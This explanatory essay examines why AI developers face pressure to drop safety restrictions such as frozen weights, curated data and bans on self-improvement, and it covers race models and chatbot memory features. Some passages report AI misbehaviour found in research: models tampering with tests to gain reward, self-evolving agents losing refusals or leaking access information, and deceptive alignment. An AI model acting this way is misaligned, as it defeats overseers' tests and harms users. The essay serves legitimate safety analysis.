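# Commercial and research pressure on AI developers to give up safety restrictions on learning, scale and training

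## Which restrictions might make an AI system safer, and how?

A restriction is a limit that a developer places on how it builds or trains an AI system to make the system safer or easier to check. For example, a developer might cap the size of a model or refuse to train it on texts about pathogens. Developers face pressure to give up their restrictions because a rival without them may sell a more capable product.

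In August 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman asked readers of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, which design features would make one AI system safer than another of equal ability. His own list dealt mostly with human oversight. It included systems whose decisions humans approve, that split their work into steps humans can follow, and that have little information about their own situation. The user ghostwheel (now shown as Jemal Young) focused on how a system is built and trained. That list, which opens with "maybe", includes "not too big", no self-improvement, no continual learning (lasting changes to a system from its experience after release) and curated training data. Another comment proposed training models only on closed-ended tasks, such as predicting the next piece of text in an existing dataset, rather than rewarding them for the results they achieve.

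The thread contains little argument for any of these five restrictions, so the case for them has to come mostly from later research. That case is much stronger for some than for others.

### How developers build and release a model

A language model is a network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Training adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights.

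The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training. In pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so this stage can be called imitation training. Developers then refine the model, either by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or on a check that a computer can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

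The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, including the user's question, the conversation so far and any documents. This text disappears at the end of a session unless other software stores it. An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, so that it can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. For example, an agent fixing a program opens the files, makes the correction, runs the program and tries again if it fails, whereas a chatbot suggests the correction.

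The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence for a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the developer stops changing the weights, so users receive the same model that evaluators tested. Praising a chatbot for a good answer does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. Developers update their products, but they train each new version away from users and can test it again before release.

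### Frozen weights

Under the simplest ban on continual learning, a model's weights must not change in response to anything it encounters after release. The argument for the ban is that safety test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested.

The Oxford essay illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, evaluators ask CodeBot to write malware. It refuses and explains why, so it passes. Suppose its weights then update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects one of its suggestions. Some users object when it refuses, saying they work in security and need the code to test their own systems. Many are telling the truth. Since the updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns that people who object to a refusal are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less often. Six months later, the evaluators' report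 still describes an assistant that declines to write malware. The report was accurate about the weights they tested, but those weights are no longer in use.

CodeBot was vulnerable even though no one attacked it, because a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it knows. Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model can forget to refuse harmful requests just as it can forget how to code in one language. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that malicious users could deliberately cause the same loss by feeding the model poisoned data. Continuous testing would help less than one might hope, because a model that learns from everything it encounters also learns from the tests.

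Only a change to the model's weights breaks this restriction as worded. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts continual learning by where the change is stored. A change can stay in the context window and disappear when the session ends. It can also go into an external store, such as a file of memories, where it persists without changing the weights, or into the weights themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also treats changes to the weights separately, because a developer can delete a harmful document from a store but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

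Still, stored memory alone can invalidate a safety test. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent three rounds of practice on ordinary software problems and let it write down the strategies that had worked. The weights of the underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, never changed. When they then asked the agent for harmful code, it refused 99.4% of requests without those notes in its context window and 54.4% with them. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This is one agent on one benchmark, but other groups have found the same tendency. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined steadily over as many as 800 steps, even when the experience was benign. In *SEABench* (2026), an agent that had updated itself disclosed access information that an unchanged copy kept private.

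The boundary therefore needs two parts. Updating a released model's weights through use is an outright breach, while lasting memory is a partial one whose seriousness depends on how far it can change the system and whether people can read it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on agents that learn on the job, treats updates as much more worrying when people cannot read them and when they are unbounded, so that the system can drift arbitrarily far from the version evaluators tested. A short text file of notes is bounded and readable, but a memory that holds months of experience and is shared by many copies of a model could be unbounded and unreadable. Evaluators would also struggle to build a realistic imitation of such a memory before release.

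Some researchers reject the idea that a fixed system is safer. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, argues that as the world changes, a fixed policy either degrades unsafely or needs human intervention, which has risks of its own. The argument has some merit, since a coding assistant frozen in January will not know about a security flaw discovered in March. But the restriction still allows the developer to release a new, tested version in April. The argument is therefore much stronger against leaving a model unchanged for years than against freezing it between releases.

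### No part in self-improvement

This restriction keeps a system from helping to make itself or its successor more capable. The system may not edit its own weights or code, set its own rewards, generate its own training tasks or design the next model. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* treats the ability to self-modify as a risk factor in its own right, especially where a system can reach the mechanism that generates its rewards and could therefore change what it is rewarded for.

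Training itself can also make a system less safe gradually, even if the system doesn't tamper with anything. When people train a model, they choose the data and can include examples of safe behaviour. A system that trains itself makes those choices without them. Shao and colleagues tested several models that had improved this way, including one type that alternately invents coding problems and solves them. All scored worse on safety benchmarks afterwards. In a longer run of 200 training steps, with a measurement every ten, safety declined gradually. An agent trained to use a computer, which drew up its own curriculum from its failures, stopped avoiding phishing websites. These were fairly small open models, and a large company would presumably take more care, but the results show that safety can decline without anyone intending it.

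It is harder to say when a developer has given up this restriction. An engineer who asks a coding assistant to fix a bug in the company's training software has already given AI a small part in its own improvement. The other extreme is full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build their successors with no human involvement, and many cases fall in between. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly, with no training. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Nobody has yet replicated this, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that stopped them working. Every session also began again from the original weights, so the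 gains did not build on each other.

The result is modest, but it is a very literal breach of the restriction. The researchers themselves want a person to approve every model that an AI system makes in this way. This suggests a workable rule: the restriction has been abandoned once a system's changes to itself or its successor take effect before a person has checked them.

### Curated training data

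Developers can remove dangerous material from the data before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. The usual alternative is to train on nearly everything and then teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal leaves the knowledge in place, and a determined user can often get at it with a clever prompt or further training. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that once a base model has a capability, it is extremely hard to remove.

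They tested the alternative on medicine, as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They wanted models with little medical knowledge but intact knowledge of related subjects such as biology. A classifier marked medical content in the training text, either whole documents or individual tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model learned nothing from the marked parts. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, filtering tokens produced what they call a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning that a model trained on unfiltered text needed about one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text equally well. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. The token-filtered models did roughly as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

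Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, contrary to the worry that a model ignorant of a subject might not recognise which requests to refuse. Filtering also worked better as models grew, but even the largest had only 1.8 billion weights, which is tiny by commercial standards, and medicine is only a proxy for the real concern. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that removes documents related to biological threats, which are closer to that concern.

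Most leading developers already do some basic filtering of training data, so giving up this restriction is a matter of degree. A company abandons it when it knowingly trains on material it had judged too dangerous, or when it stops checking for such material. Even if the dataset stays filtered, a system that goes on learning after release can pick up from its users what the developer withheld, perhaps one innocuous-looking item at a time, as *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns. Filtering is therefore much less useful unless the weights are frozen.

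### Imitation instead of reward

One restriction is to train a model to predict or copy human text, without rewarding it for the outcomes of tasks. When a model predicts text from an existing dataset, the right answer is fixed before training begins, so the model cannot change it. If a developer rewards outcomes instead, training strengthens whatever behavior led to the reward. That may include earning the reward in a way the developer never intended, which is known as reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can write a better program or tamper with the tests.

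Training a model to imitate people leaves a smaller gap between what the developer asks for and what training encourages. It doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since people lie and cheat in writing too. The gap probably widens with longer tasks, because there are more ways to reach the end and fewer people can follow all the steps.

On a strict reading, developers broke the restriction to imitation learning years ago, when they began to reward chatbots for answers that people preferred. A more useful line separates rewards for a single answer that a person can read from agentic reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcome of a long task it carries out with tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives some idea of what can happen beyond that line. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company saw failures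 that its pre-release tests had not captured, and it paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. OpenAI observes that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. That could be true however the model was trained, so the episode only partly supports the case for imitation.

### Modest size

"Not too big" is the vaguest item on ghostwheel's list and the one with the least direct evidence. Stein-Perlman had quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who guessed that, at the same level of capability, smaller language models inside better agent software would make the world safer. He thought this would make oversight easier and lower the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while holding other aims. Another commenter argued that if safety is a list of conditions a model must meet, then the more weights a model has,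 the more different models can meet every condition, and these may differ in ways nobody has checked. The same commenter admitted that training reaches only a small share of the possible models. Someone else asked why more possible solutions should mean more danger, and got no answer.

A simpler and better argument is that a small model can do less, and so can do less harm. But this makes the restriction a limit on capability, and counting weights is a poor way to enforce such a limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after pretraining and from extra computation while the model is in use, so a developer could hold the number of weights steady and still end up with a far more capable system. A better ceiling would apply to effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms,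 though even that misses the computation a model uses after release. An anonymous contributor to the thread wanted developers to release a model only if it is "dumb" in some measurable way, which may be closer to what ghostwheel had in mind. A developer gives up the restriction when it exceeds the ceiling it set, or raises the ceiling to make room for its next model.

### Two objections

Charlie Steiner, who also answered in the thread, objected that people were conflating safety with alignment. A limit may make a system safe without making it aligned, which would mean that it actually wants to do good things. He argued that putting a human in charge of an AI's decisions helps when the AI is less intelligent than the human, but does little once the AI is more intelligent. Some limits even work against alignment, because a system that knows little about the world is less able to do good in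 it.

Stein-Perlman mostly agreed. He replied that this limited kind of safety is still worth having as long as nobody mistakes it for the final goal, and that a developer can sometimes withhold an ability that the task does not require. His reply seems right, and the CodeBot example strengthens it. Restrictions cannot replace alignment, but if a developer has managed to train good behaviour into a model, freezing its weights can stop later training from undoing it.

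Stein-Perlman himself raised the other, more awkward objection, that a safer way of building AI is nearly useless if it falls far behind the unsafe ways. Seth Herd similarly answered that a perfectly safe system would probably come too late to matter if it arrived five years after the first self-improving general AI. Another comment quoted Yo Shavit, who expected such safety principles to disappear unless people insisted on them.

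The forum post *Bounded AI might be viable* replies by first conceding that the biggest laboratories have no interest in systems that are safe because they are limited. But it argues that if someone showed such systems could work at a small sacrifice of short-term profit, the race towards general AI might stop being the dominant way of thinking about the field. The reply depends entirely on that demonstration, which is far from certain. Stein-Perlman's standard also still applies, because a limited system has to stay close enough to its rivals for people to choose it. How close it stays depends on how far the restriction sets its developer back. Where the evidence allows, this can be expressed as the number of months the developer falls behind a rival that does without the restriction.

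## Why would a developer drop a restriction it believes in?

A company may drop a restriction it believes makes its models safer if keeping it means losing customers or staff to a rival without the restriction. The pressure depends on how much capability or revenue the developer gives up by keeping it. Lost revenue is hard to compare between restrictions, but lost capability is easier because it can be expressed as a delay behind an otherwise identical rival. This works because the developer recovers most of the lost capability over time, as budgets grow and algorithms improve.

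### Turning a restriction into months

Suppose a developer needs a certain amount of effective compute to reach some level of capability, and a developer that keeps the restriction needs k times as much. If the effective compute of both grows g-fold a year, it grows by a factor of g^t in t years. The restricted developer reaches the level its rival has today when g^t equals k, so

delay in years = ln(k) / ln(g)

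where ln is the natural logarithm.

If, as a rough estimate, training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful each year, then g is 15. A restriction that quadruples the compute needed (k = 4) then delays a developer by ln(4)/ln(15) = 0.51 years, or about six months. One that doubles it causes a delay of about three months, and one that adds 1% causes a delay of little more than a day. Slower growth lengthens every delay. If algorithms stopped improving and g fell to 5, the fourfold restriction would delay the developer by ten months.

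A developer that kept both the restriction that doubles the compute required and the one that quadruples it would need eight times the compute. The two delays would add up to about nine months. The formula gives a fixed lag, so the developer would stay nine months behind as long as both companies grew at the same rate. But a company that trails may earn less, buy fewer chips and grow more slowly. If its effective compute grew 12-fold a year and a rival's grew 15-fold, it would fall roughly another month behind each year.

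The same calculation can measure what a restriction achieves. At g = 15, the 7,000-fold slowdown that Rathi and Radford got by filtering out medical text equals a delay of more than three years in medicine. This extrapolates far from a result on small models, but it illustrates why a developer should look for restrictions with a very large k for the dangerous ability and a k close to 1 for everything its customers pay for.

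The formula fails when a restriction removes an ability that no amount of compute can restore. A model with frozen weights and no stored memory has no record of what a customer's staff decided last week, and a much more capable model next year won't have one either. Here k is infinite and the delay has no limit. The formula also leaves out drawbacks that arise after training, such as the time a person takes to approve each action, and the value of the lost months. A three-month delay may hardly matter to a company selling accounting software, but it could matter enormously to one that expects the first developer of very capable AI to lead the field permanently.

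### How much delay can a developer afford?

The gaps between existing developers provide a point of comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the other three companies were two to four months behind OpenAI. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the four could easily be wrong.

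Even with perfect scores, a gap in months would depend on how it is defined, because companies release new models only at intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a trailing model can be compared with the next better frontier model, the next worse one, or a trend line fitted through all of them. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was two months behind if compared with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored slightly higher in February, but four months behind if compared with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored slightly lower in December.

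Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, by Epoch AI's count. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a performance gap of only 2.7% in Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The two findings are compatible because the time needed to close a gap in scores depends on how fast scores are rising, and even a small gap can take months.

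The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to measure. Epoch AI puts it at four months, or eight points, on average since January 2026. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months, so this estimate also depends on the method. Newer figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are closer to the longer estimate, with a gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Some of that difference may arise because outside companies often run the open models in private tests and may run them badly.

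A restriction that delays a developer by a day is negligible compared with these gaps. One that doubles the compute needed would erase most of the gap between the first and last of the four American companies. One that quadruples it would put the leader behind all three of its domestic rivals and roughly level with models that customers can download. A lead of L years can offset any k up to g^L, so a lead of two and a half months offsets a k of about 1.8, and a lead of seven months offsets a k of nearly 5.

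This seems to imply that a company with a comfortable lead could use that lead for safety, and that several companies could keep an expensive restriction if they all kept it. Whether they would depends on what each expects the others to do.

### A race that makes everyone less safe

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

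A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins as long as the AI works, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

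Suppose two teams race with full enmity (e = 1), µ = 1, and no idea how capable either of them is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and its AI always works, so each has an expected value of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to about 51% and its AI works 99% of the time, so its expected value rises to about 0.505. The other team has the same reason to cut. Each team gains by cutting further until both reach s = 0.5, where the benefit of a slightly better chance of winning exactly equals the harm from the added risk. The race then ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected value is only 0.25, half of what it would be if both had stayed completely safe. Neither team can do better by raising its safety alone.

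This most directly explains why a developer would drop a restriction it believes in. Neither team doubts that the precautions work, and each would prefer that both teams take them.

In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities settle on s = µ/(en), or on complete safety if that exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A higher µ makes it safer, because differences in skill then decide the race and skimping on precautions gains little. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where all teams know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

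| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the outcome worse in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on less safety. When everyone's capability is public, the size of its lead limits how much safety the leader chooses. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3 over the second team, it chooses s = 0.3, the most caution it can take without giving that team a reason to overtake it. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to the ignorant case, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today developers can look up one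 another's benchmark scores, so the right-hand column probably fits them best.

Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for companies that sell software. It assumes a single race with one prize, whereas a real developer that comes second can still sell its system and try again a few months later. That should weaken the pressure, though less so for executives who believe that the first very capable system will decide everything. The model also has no regulator and no binding agreements, as one reader noted in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper. Another reader objected that teams need some safety to build an AI that works in the real world. If so, the first precautions would not put a team behind, and the race should never drive safety to zero.

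The model is probably too optimistic because it assumes that teams know exactly how much risk each cut in safety adds. Real developers disagree about this, and the one that thinks a restriction is pointless will drop it first. Its rivals then face competitive pressure to do the same, even if their own estimate of the danger has not changed.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring technical approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks. For the restrictions here, the model implies that research would help by finding versions with a low k.

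### Systems that advise and systems that act

Some restrictions may have a high k however well developers design them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues this about a proposal to build only "tool AIs", which answer questions and leave people to act on the answers. The standard example is Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. Gwern thinks such systems will lose to agents because agents are more useful and will also become more intelligent.

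The economic half of the argument is that people slow decisions down. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed of the whole process. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Eventually the person may also make the results worse. In chess tournaments where people played alongside computers, the human partner at first chose most of the moves, later picked among the computer's suggestions, and by around 2007 often made the mistakes that lost games.

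Gwern's second, less obvious claim is that a system that can choose what to look at, which examples to learn from and which experiments to try will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever people give it. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. If no quantity of human games would have taken it that far, then imitation training had an infinite k for superhuman Go. Gwern extends the point to systems that tune their own training and design new networks, so the argument also applies to the ban on self-improvement.

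Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. This holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, which is what safety researchers worry about. Much of the evidence concerns mild "actions", such as concentrating on one part of an image or asking for a label on a confusing example. A developer could allow all of these and still refuse to let the finished system send emails or move money. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but expects the pressure to remain.

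Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that the value of learning does not mean a product must learn while in use. People learn as they work, as a surgeon does by operating, but Drexler points out that an expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still be an expert. Software makes it easy to separate learning from working, because a developer can train a system in one place and release a fixed copy that works without learning anything.

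Drexler also argues that centralized learning is better business. A self-driving car that learned only from its own trips would learn slowly and repeat mistakes that other cars had already made. If N cars send their experience to a central developer, the developer collects a given amount of experience N times faster than one car would and spreads the cost of training over all of them. It can then test the improved software before sending it out. Drexler thinks companies will therefore have little reason to build systems that modify themselves, because customers want services, such as a translated contract, a safe journey or a working design.

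This reply is strong for frozen weights because it shows how a developer can benefit from its users' experience and still test every version. It works best for lessons that many users share, and less well for those that only one customer's system needs.

Drexler's case against self-improvement is weaker. He distinguishes people who take part in AI research, and so may slow it down, from people who set its goals or monitor it from outside, who he argues need not slow it. But a rule that someone must check each change before it takes effect makes that person a participant, because the research has to wait for them. The faster the rest of the research runs, the more progress is lost during each wait. Drexler himself expects self-directed general AI to arrive unless people actively prevent it, because so many want to build it.

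He agrees with Gwern that speed will push people to hand some decisions to AI, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. He expects people to keep making strategic decisions, where there is time to choose among options an AI has prepared.

So far, Gwern has been right about restrictions on acting, and Drexler about restrictions on learning. Developers sell agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to a book on AI risk, agrees with Gwern that agents make business sense because users want them. But pressure to let systems act has not automatically become pressure to let them learn during use. These agents mostly still run on weights that the developer trained elsewhere and froze before release, as Drexler said they could.

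### What rewards a developer for keeping a restriction?

In the race model, safety always slows developers down, but in a market it can also attract customers. Users can ignore a chatbot's bad suggestion, while an agent with the same fault may delete files before anyone notices. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* accepts that safety will become essential to models' usefulness as they become more agentic, and so customers will pay for it. But the essay doubts that markets will adjust in time. Airlines have always had strong reasons to avoid crashes, yet the rate of deaths per kilometre flown took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold. AI is changing much faster than aircraft did, and it can go wrong in many more ways.

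Customers' demand for reliability also supports some restrictions more than others. A bank that has spent months testing a model has good reason to want the same model next month, which gives the developer a commercial reason to keep the weights frozen. But the bank will never notice whether the developer removed texts about pathogens from the training data. Customers reward precautions against failures that would harm them, and most will never be harmed by someone misusing a model's knowledge of pathogens.

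Liability could cover some of the harm that customers ignore. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI companies to stay liable under existing law for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he does not think this is enough to ensure safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees on both points and says the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that a company can lose no more than it owns. A disaster ten times larger than its total assets costs its shareholders no more than one that just bankrupts it, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to deter companies from risking the largest disasters, where the restrictions matter most.

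The incentive Amodei knows best is recruitment. He says many of the people Anthropic hires join because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and competition for talent and reputation pushes the others to copy it. He says the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

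If the researchers a precaution attracts make up half the speed lost to it, a team gains only half as much by skimping. In the race model, this has the same effect as doubling µ. For two hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 42%, which is a large improvement but still a terrible risk.

The evidence that recruitment works this way is Amodei's own account, which does not name the practices or the companies. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, but his essay gives no figures for either. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, thinks it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He likes the recruitment story but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies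 to overestimate how much recruits care. Some practices are also hard for outsiders to see. Before joining a company, a candidate can find out whether its product learns from users, but can hardly judge how carefully the company filters its data.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that Anthropic is running two races at once. It tries to stay at the frontier to pull other developers towards better practices, but staying there also pushes them to build more powerful systems sooner. Amodei admits the tension. He says the strategy works best for the leading company, though it works to some extent for others, and that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz takes that admission as a reason for Anthropic to compete only on better practices, from second place if need be. He also considers the standard Anthropic sets, the "top" of that race, woefully inadequate.

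The value of the bargain depends on how much faster the field moves because Anthropic competes in it, and neither of them offers an estimate. Even modest improvements in other companies' practices are worth having if those companies would have advanced almost as quickly anyway, but the improvements would need to be much larger than any Amodei describes if Anthropic's models bring forward its rivals' releases by many months. Besides relying on Anthropic's example, his essay proposes legislation to slow frontier AI development and set speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The legislation would apply equally to companies that don't care what their recruits think.

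## What do customers want that a frozen model cannot give them?

Customers would still want things that the restrictions rule out, even if a law bound every developer equally. Suppose an insurance company hires a claims handler. She remembers what her manager told her yesterday, and within a few months she knows which surveyors the office trusts and which of its written rules it ignores. She also gets better at settling claims, because she sees which of her decisions hold up. A model with frozen weights and a context window that empties after every session does none of this.

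These demands put pressure on different restrictions. A system needs only a store of text outside its weights to remember its user, but this partly breaches the ban on continual learning. A similar store could hold a firm's unwritten practices, or a model could learn them by continuing to train on the firm's work. Improving from results usually means rewarding a model for good outcomes and changing its weights, which violates both the freeze and the restriction to imitation training. Some researchers think general capability depends on this kind of learning, but customers want it for more ordinary reasons.

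### Remembering the user

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small share of its users on 13 February 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish. When she later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. Without memory, she would have to mention the jellyfish again. OpenAI launched the feature that April, and by 5 September it was available to free users and firms.

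This first version kept a list of facts, mostly ones the user had asked it to keep. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) compares it to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying subscriber's past conversations, and free users got a lighter version from 3 June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the change pointed towards "AI systems that get to know you over your life", as TechRound reported. Subscribers got better recall of old conversations in January 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* (2026), and the much-changed system announced in *Dreaming* followed later that year.

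Anthropic started later. In August 2025 its chatbot, Claude, became able to refer back to earlier conversations, and that autumn it became able to keep separate memories for separate purposes, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings memory to Claude's free plan*. Free users got memory in March 2026. On 25 August the company extended it to Cowork, where Claude carries out longer tasks, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Google's Gemini also had stored memories by March 2026, since Particle's *Anthropic Makes Claude’s Memory Free, Adds Prompt-Based Imports* lists it among the rivals whose memories users could copy into Claude.

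Claude and ChatGPT can remember users without any change to the models' weights. Glennon explains in *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It* that after each chat, Claude extracts details such as the user's job and preferences and adds them to a running summary. ChatGPT's "dreaming" process runs in the background, reading across many conversations and revising stored memories. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. When the user starts a new conversation, the software retrieves stored details and inserts them into the context window alongside the question. Two users with different memories therefore use the same model, but it receives different text for each of them.

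Manthan Gupta, an outsider who ran experiments to learn how ChatGPT's memory works, found it simpler than he expected. According to LLMrefs' *How ChatGPT memory works, reverse engineered*, he found that the software gives the model a structured set of stored information with every message and does not search old conversations. OpenAI may well have changed the details since.

The newer systems seem to remember better. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives scores for 2025 and 2026 from tests that OpenAI designed and ran itself. Recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, success at following the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and the score on questions where the passage of time matters from 52.2% to 75.1%.

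But memory has become less bounded and harder for users to inspect. In 2024 a user could read every saved fact and delete any of them. ChatGPT now revises what it draws from past chats without being asked, and OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on how much of that history ChatGPT can use. Users see a summary, which they can correct, and they can switch the feature off, after which OpenAI schedules the remembered information for deletion within 30 days.

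Agents also use the memory store. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) explain that a user can text a dot from a phone and it will use the same memory as in the app. If that memory contains a false belief, a dot could now take a wrong action because of it when nobody is watching.

Some users want ChatGPT to remember less about them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the April 2025 memory upgrade made a huge difference to how ChatGPT works, and he disliked some of the results. He tries a lot of silly things with these models, and he wrote that he did not want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect his real work. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes this as context collapse, in which information from one part of a person's life spills into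 another. OpenAI has responded by adding more settings. Since August 2026, users have been able to restrict an existing project to its own memory, and temporary chats ignore memory unless the user chooses otherwise.

Claude's memory now leaves out topics such as health and beliefs unless the user opts in. Anthropic explained the option by saying that some people may find it useful for Claude to remember things that others consider sensitive, according to Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*. Even with the setting on, Claude does not save a user's criminal history or immigration status.

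### Learning how a firm really works

A firm's staff know many things they have never written down. Kevin Li, a co-founder of the startup Devotion AI Labs, gave Tech.eu the example of a finance team with five conflicting data sources. A frontier model can only guess which one the team trusts.

Firms have two established ways to give a model knowledge of their business. Retrieval-augmented generation searches the firm's documents and puts relevant passages into the context window, but it can't find what nobody wrote down. Fine-tuning trains the model's weights further on the firm's material. Li argues that most firms lack the computing resources to fine-tune large models and would have to keep paying to repeat the process as their policies changed.

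Devotion proposes to put a small model between a firm's staff and a frontier model. The small model would learn continuously from the firm's workflows and from experts' corrections, then use what it had learned to improve each request before passing it on. Devotion claims that its product makes answers more accurate and uses fewer tokens. It names no customers, but says it is in commercial discussions with some of Europe's largest listed companies.

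Under this design the frontier developer keeps its weights frozen, but the system the firm uses changes all the time. Continually updating the small model's weights is an outright breach of the restriction, although the model's influence passes through written requests that a person could inspect. If someone does read them, the small model is easier to monitor than a frontier model that updates its own weights.

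Ian Murrin, another co-founder, objects to storing lessons only as text. He says that when an expert corrects a system that works from a map of the firm's data, the correction becomes one more entry and the model gets no better at the work. He is right about the model, but this may not matter to the firm. If the finance team trusts the second of its five sources, one sentence saying so in the context window solves Li's problem, and an auditor can read it. The objection is stronger for judgement that experts cannot put into words, such as a claims handler's sense that an invoice looks wrong.

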